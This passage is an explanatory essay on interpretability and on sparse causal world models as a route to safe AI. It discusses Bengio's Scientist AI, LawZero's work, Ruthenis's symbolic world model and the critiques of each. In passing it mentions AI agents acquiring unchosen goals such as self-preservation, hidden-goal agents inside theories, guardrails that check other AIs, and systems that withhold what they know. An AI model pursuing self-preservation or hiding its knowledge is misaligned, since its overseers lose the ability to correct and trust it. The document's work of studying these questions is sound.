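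Outside confirmation is limited so far. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary by two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the original paper's authors while the work was still changing, so their commentary is closer to a detailed review than a replication.

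### Separate subspaces and superposition in one model

Shai and colleagues found subspaces at right angles, while the toy model of superposition packs features into overlapping directions. Both can happen in one model because the interference that overlap causes depends on how often features are active together.

Suppose a model of width 1,000 has 5,000 components that need two dimensions each. Keeping them all at right angles would take 10,000 dimensions. If the model places them at random, a signal of length 1 in one component adds about 2/1,000 to the squared interference in any other. With 25 components active at once, the total squared interference in each is about 24 × 0.002 = 0.05, compared with a squared signal of 1. With all 5,000 active, it would be about 10, and the signal would be lost.

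The five processes in the token experiment were active at every step, so any overlap between them would have caused constant interference, and there were enough dimensions to avoid it. Most of what a language model represents is irrelevant to any given sentence, so we would expect it to keep the few things it always needs, such as position in the text, nearly separate, and to let thousands of rarer ones overlap. The J-space fits the second case, because its directions outnumber the dimensions and can be told apart only when few are active at once.

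Overlap between directions can also represent similarity. Shai and colleagues found that, within the subspace for one process, contexts with similar futures had similar vectors, even when the network had dimensions to spare. A sparse autoencoder that treats every direction as a separate feature would split such a subspace into pieces, as it does with the circle of weekdays.

Anyone who wants to read the model still has to find the subspaces. Shai and colleagues found them because they had built the processes and could vary one at a time, which is impossible with natural text when nobody knows the components. They say that finding subspaces in that case will require new tools. The Jacobian lens is one such tool for concepts with a one-word name, but it covers only a small part of the activations. So even if training factorises a model without help, a constraint that puts the parts in individual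 units and weights could make them much easier to find.

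## Sparse causal world models as a route to safe AI

Researchers could build a system that writes down its separate parts, instead of searching a network for them. Two proposals from 2025 would each do this with a world model, an explicit account of how the world works, made of small pieces that people can read one at a time. Both base much of their case for safety on this structure.

### Theories and answers in Scientist AI

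Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, which explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. They offer it as an alternative to AI agents trained to imitate or please people, which they fear will acquire goals that nobody chose, such as self-preservation. Scientist AI combines a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that answers questions. Each sample from the world model is a piece of a causal model. It specifies some statements about the world, whether each is true, and which statements directly cause which.

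The world model should produce each theory with a probability proportional to

2^(−L) · P(data | theory),

where L is the theory's length in bits in some chosen language. Each extra bit halves the first term, so a longer theory has to explain the data better to stay competitive. The inference machine then averages over the theories. If two theories are equally probable, and an action has a 20% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other, the answer should be 10%. Ordinary training might settle on the second theory alone, because it fits the data just as well.

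Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because a model of the world can be much simpler than the skill of answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page, but strong play takes a large network. Anyone with the rules can generate unlimited games, and AlphaGo, the program that outplayed the best humans, learned from games generated this way. The researchers hope to train the inference machine similarly, on examples simulated from learned theories, so that the system would need real data mainly to find the theories.

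### Why short theories should be sparse

Specifying a variable's causes takes bits, so short theories tend to give each variable few direct causes. They also tend to introduce abstract variables that replace many links with a few. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect the world model to produce sparse causal models made of many small mechanisms. People should be able to read these models for the same reason they can read scientific theories, which are concise and use mathematics or ordinary language.

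This is a soft constraint, and it weakens as data accumulate. Suppose a theory has 1,000 binary variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Specifying which two to link takes about 20 bits, ignoring the bits needed to state how strong the link is. The link is worth including once it shortens the description of the data by 20 bits.

| How often one variable predicts the other correctly | Bits saved per observation | Observations needed to justify the link |
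|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.92 | 22 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | About 2,800 |
| 51% | 0.00029 | About 69,000 |

Bengio's earlier sparse factor graph would leave out weak links to stay useful for reasoning. In the newer approach, whether a weak link is included depends on the data. This reduces the risk of losing capability in a world with many weak dependencies, but with enough data about such a world, the best theory will be long and dense.

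The same arithmetic supports part of the safety argument. A theory that fits the data might also contain an agent with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that describing such an agent takes extra bits, and ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable. If those bits never improve the predictions, more data can't make up for the penalty. But a theory has to describe some agents to predict a world full of people, and those descriptions do improve the fit. Bengio answers that predicting what an agent will do is different from being an agent.

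### Why the fast answers stay opaque

Questions can be hard to answer even with a readable theory. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a theory states how likely rain is to wet the grass. Working out from wet grass whether it rained also requires considering every other cause, such as a sprinkler, and every variable the question leaves out. With 30 unstated yes-or-no variables, there are about a billion combinations. The researchers therefore propose training a neural network to approximate the answer.

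They accept that the network's quick answers will generally remain uninterpretable, and compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but relies in daily life on intuitions that are hard to put into words. Someone who wanted to understand an answer could ask for an explanation and then question any part of it in more detail.

Bengio and colleagues nevertheless claim that this design can have predictive power "as strong or stronger" than that of a single large network while being much more interpretable. One reason is that a theory that separates causes should generalise better when conditions change. Another is that the design allows theories of any size. If a subject has no compact theory, the world model could use all the parameters of a trained predictor as its theory. They call this a last resort because it takes so many bits. This option makes it more plausible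 that the design can match ordinary networks, but wherever the system uses it, the theory is an opaque network and the gain in interpretability is lost.

Neither reason is an experimental result. Researchers have sampled causal models approximately from the posterior using GFlowNets, networks that learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a given score. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that those models were small and covered narrow domains, and that how to scale the method remained to be shown. SPARTAN is encouraging because it predicted about as well with a sparse graph as a transformer did without one, but in its simulations the researchers told it what the objects were, whereas Scientist AI would have to find its own variables.

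### LawZero's work up to late 2026

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. His talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) explains where the variables come from. In a classical probabilistic model, a variable gets its meaning from examples of its values, which is a problem for variables that nobody observes. Scientist AI instead names each variable with a sentence, which the network reads. There are as many possible variables as there are sentences, so Bengio relies on language models' ability to generalise to sentences they haven't seen.

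The training data would distinguish claims from established facts. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data would record that someone wrote this, which is true. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio says that training would also make the network estimate the probability that the Earth is flat, since that is one possible cause of the claim. The network should then rate false beliefs as the better explanation.

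*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that estimates how likely one statement is to be true, given others. It can answer directly or with the help of an Explainer, which proposes relevant statements. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. The Predictor would estimate how likely the sketch is to be correct, and how likely the conjecture is to be true if the sketch is correct and if it is not. The system would then average the results. The user can inspect the sketch, but the probabilities still come from a neural network.

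The paper proves that, under assumptions about training, a dangerous Predictor is unlikely to emerge. One of these assumptions is also called sparsity, but it means that dangerous Predictors are rare among all possible ones, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. This assumption doesn't concern how many causes each variable has, so the proof provides no evidence that sparse theories predict as well as ordinary networks.

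The published case for Scientist AI rests mainly on theory. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that converts raw text into marked statements but gives no complete algorithm for it. Bengio expects the rest of the system to reuse current architectures and training tools. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip-maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

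One property LawZero wants to train for is coherence, which means that a predictor gives the same probability whether it answers directly or averages over explanations. Suppose a source is careful with probability 0.7, and its claim is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. The claim should then have a probability of 0.78. In an independent test of this property, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current language models for each of these kinds of probability in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence another.

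The two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave direct answers that differed from their own averages by a mean of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger discrepancies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, answers with larger discrepancies tended to be less accurate.

The best ordinary models are thus already close to coherent on small problems, and LawZero's training would have to prove its value on harder ones. Potash also specified the possible explanations in advance, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can find a good explanation itself, which is the Explainer's job.

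### Ruthenis's plan for a symbolic world model

In *Research Agenda*, alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis (2025) proposes to synthesise a standalone world model that people can read in full. It would be written in a symbolic language such as Python and organised so that readers can find what they need. Reading it would be like studying a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. He hopes people could extract knowledge from it that would help make AI safe, without having to build an agent.

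His main argument is that people already have such a model in their heads. They can hold only a few things in working memory, yet they understand economies, organisms and large programs by breaking them into parts. They also reason from the whole to a part. For example, they can predict how a recession will affect one company without working out its effect on every other company. Ruthenis concludes that the world can be understood in "locally simple" steps, each simple given the ones before it, and that this is a fact about the world and not only about people.

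Like Bengio's argument from short sentences, this one is weakened because people have small working memories and would divide anything into small steps. People's successful predictions show that many parts of the world have this structure, but are weaker evidence about the parts that people predict badly. Ruthenis grants that people may reach some of their concepts only through intuition, but considers human world models "symbolic enough".

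He also draws on the theory of natural abstractions, which John Wentworth and David Lorell are developing. According to this theory, the low-level parts of a system are independent of one another given its high-level state, and that state consists of the information the parts share. The earlier example, in which nine variables each copy a hidden tenth variable with probability 0.9, has this form. A majority vote among all nine recovers the hidden variable 99.9% of the time, and a vote among any seven recovers it 99.7% of the time. Observers who see different parts of a system can therefore arrive at the same high-level variable.

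Compression should find such variables because storing shared information once takes less space. Recording the nine variables separately takes nine bits, while a code that uses the hidden variable needs about 5.2 on average. Ruthenis expects that a sufficiently powerful compressor, given enough varied data, would build a hierarchy of such abstractions. He would measure the length of the result in a language that people already understand, to keep it readable.

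He has not built such a compressor. He divides the task into three problems and reports different progress on each:

- Learning an abstraction from many samples of the variables that carry it. He considers the theory well developed.
- Recognising a known abstraction when it appears in different variables, as when an object moves across an image. He has a conceptual picture but no formal theory.
- Dividing raw data into suitable samples. He has only preliminary ideas.

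These problems also depend on one another, because a system needs suitable samples to learn abstractions but must already know some abstractions to recognise suitable samples. Ruthenis optimistically expects the work to take three to five years.

### Limits on what a readable theory can express

Critics of these proposals raise three separate doubts: whether a readable theory of the world exists, whether training could find it, and whether using it would take too much computation. In Go, for example, perfect play is easy to express as a short program that searches every possible game, but running that program would take far more computation than anyone has.

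The most basic doubt is that the world is too messy for a compact theory. Ruthenis replies that human understanding proves otherwise. A commenter on his agenda cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that a computable predictor must itself be complex to learn to predict complex sequences. Ruthenis answered that a complex model can still be easy to navigate, just as people can look up a Wikipedia article and follow its links without holding the whole encyclopedia in mind.

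This is a good reply to the theorem, which limits how short the whole theory can be but not how simple each step is. The reply doesn't show that simple steps are always enough. Extra variables can break a dense relationship into small steps, as with parity, but some relationships would need an astronomical number of steps. Both proposals therefore assume that most of the relationships that matter in the world don't need that many.

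Another concern is that the best theory may use concepts foreign to humans. Ruthenis accepts that the compressor might create its own language, but expects the compressor to define that language as briefly as possible in terms of Python. The definitions should then form a chain of simple steps that a person could follow from familiar concepts to foreign ones. Using a neural network to define a concept would make the definition long, because each of the network's parameters would count towards the length.

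A biologist's experience supports part of this reply. In the comments on *Why Not Just Train for Interpretability*, a dialogue about designing networks to be readable, the biologist describes training an unusually interpretable language model on DNA. The biologist had hoped to find one neuron for a well-known pattern 22 base pairs long, but found a group of neurons, each active at one position in the pattern. This representation was unexpected but understandable once found. Because humans already knew the pattern, the case doesn't show that they could understand concepts far from their own.

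Short definitions can also be hard to read. Programmers who compete to write the shortest possible code usually produce cryptic code, and Ruthenis expects some of this. He thinks practical adjustments, such as penalising cryptic code, could deal with it. But each adjustment trades compactness for readability, so compactness alone is not a sufficient measure of what people can understand.

### Labels and what they refer to

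In 2022 Wentworth argued that logical and probabilistic models are not inherently more interpretable than neural networks. He used a causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. If someone replaces the labels with random strings, the mathematics still works, but a reader can no longer tell what the diagram is about. Finding out whether a node stands for rain is then much like finding out whether a neuron detects trees. Wentworth sees interpretability as being about this connection between a model's parts and the world.

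The discussion beneath his argument produced several replies, each of which met with an answer:

| Reply | Answer |
|---|---|
| If a probabilistic model does with 5 unlabelled parameters what a network does with 5,000, it is easier to understand. | At a trillion against a quadrillion, people can understand neither. |
| A probabilistic model comes with a known method of inference. Finding such a method inside a neural network would be great progress, even without labels. | This is partly right, but a network and a probabilistic graph are both circuits, and both restrict which parts interact directly. |
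| People understand large symbolic models, such as game engines and epidemic simulators. | People designed those models. Methods that learn such programs automatically are at an early stage. |

The exchange leaves sparse symbolic models with a limited advantage. They have fewer parts and a clearer method of inference, but a learned model of everything from the colour of tyres to mathematical intuition could have billions of unnamed parts.

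Variables in Scientist AI are more likely to match their names than those in most models of this type, because the network reads the sentences that name them. Replacing those sentences with random strings would stop the system from working. But a network can respond to a sentence without understanding it as people do. Asked which part of his programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meanings of the variables would drift. He has arguments against this but can't rule it out completely, and suggests testing whether the meanings match those in an ordinary language model. Such tests should catch large changes but would miss any misunderstanding that both models share.

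### Limits on what training can find

Even if a readable theory exists, the search for it may fail. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls it a "bitter lesson" that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods with built-in human knowledge. A preference for sparse causal theories looks like another attempt to build in such knowledge.

Ruthenis answers that symbolic methods failed because symbolic structures are hard to search step by step, whereas neural networks are easy to improve gradually. He would therefore allow any search method whose output is symbolic. However, if the search takes place in a neural network, someone still has to extract the symbols from it. A researcher in program induction, the study of how to learn programs from examples, objected that the field has long combined neural methods with hierarchical representations, and asked what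 Ruthenis would do differently. Ruthenis mentioned other branches of theory but offered to give his detailed reasons only in private, so outsiders can't yet judge them.

Bengio and colleagues have a more direct reply, because they would use neural networks throughout and mainly change the training objective and how the data is presented. More computation should bring the inference machine closer to the correct probabilities, and it wouldn't run out of data because examples can be simulated. In this respect their plan follows Sutton's advice.

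Even if a training objective has one best solution, training may not reach it. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, since a better theory may lie somewhere nobody has tried. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses, so that it considers the best human ideas. This helps least where humans have no good theory.

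*Why Not Just Train for Interpretability* makes a different objection, that designers are guessing. It agrees that the world's structure involves sparsity, but "sparse" doesn't specify which things should be sparse or how to measure sparsity. Choosing these details without evidence is like drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. If the map is wrong, the failure gives little indication of how to correct it.

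One of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers replied that crude guesses have already helped. This researcher thinks sparse autoencoders find features that are closer to the true ones than neurons are, and that making the connections sparse as well improves on this further. If only an almost perfect guess could work, neither method should have found much of interest. This is convincing evidence against the strongest form of the objection. But the work on absorption showed that more readable features are not necessarily the ones the model uses, so it is less clear that the guesses are getting closer to the right answer.

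Another commenter suggested that capability could provide the missing feedback. A constraint that matches the structure of the world should make learning easier, because it rules out only wrong solutions, while one that doesn't match should reduce performance. This test is useful but imperfect, because the hardware or the optimiser can also hold sparse models back.

### Limits on what anyone can afford

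The researcher who defended weight-sparse transformers thinks the estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense ones is quite pessimistic, because the team had done little to improve efficiency. A fully readable model 100 times behind the frontier could still be very valuable for understanding how intelligence works. But it would not be enough for Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail, because Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

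Scientist AI uses most of its computation for inference, and this affects which theories it favours. Quantum physics explains molecules with a few short equations, but applying them to a large molecule takes far too much computation. Chemistry is less general and less exact, but people can use it for large molecules. Bengio and colleagues expect an AI with limited computation to favour chemistry for the same reason, and biology for still larger physical systems.

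Humans developed chemistry and biology under limited computation, which gives some reason to expect that a machine with limited computation would learn familiar concepts too. But a system with far more computation might work directly at a lower level and have less use for those concepts.

Limited computation is also why an opaque network might hold the knowledge that matters. Someone who has read the rules of Go knows everything in the world model but little about why one move is better than another. If the inference machine were trained only on simulated examples, it would contain only consequences of the theories, but there could be far more of these than anyone could work out. Bengio and colleagues also allow the machine to learn from real data, which could give it knowledge that no theory contains.

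Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Bengio doesn't claim to solve it. He expects that a sufficiently well-trained system's confident answers could be trusted, but concedes that it might give an uncertain answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. He considers this acceptable for a guardrail, because users can block any action the system is unsure about. Doing so would also block some harmless and useful actions, and users still couldn't learn everything the system knows.
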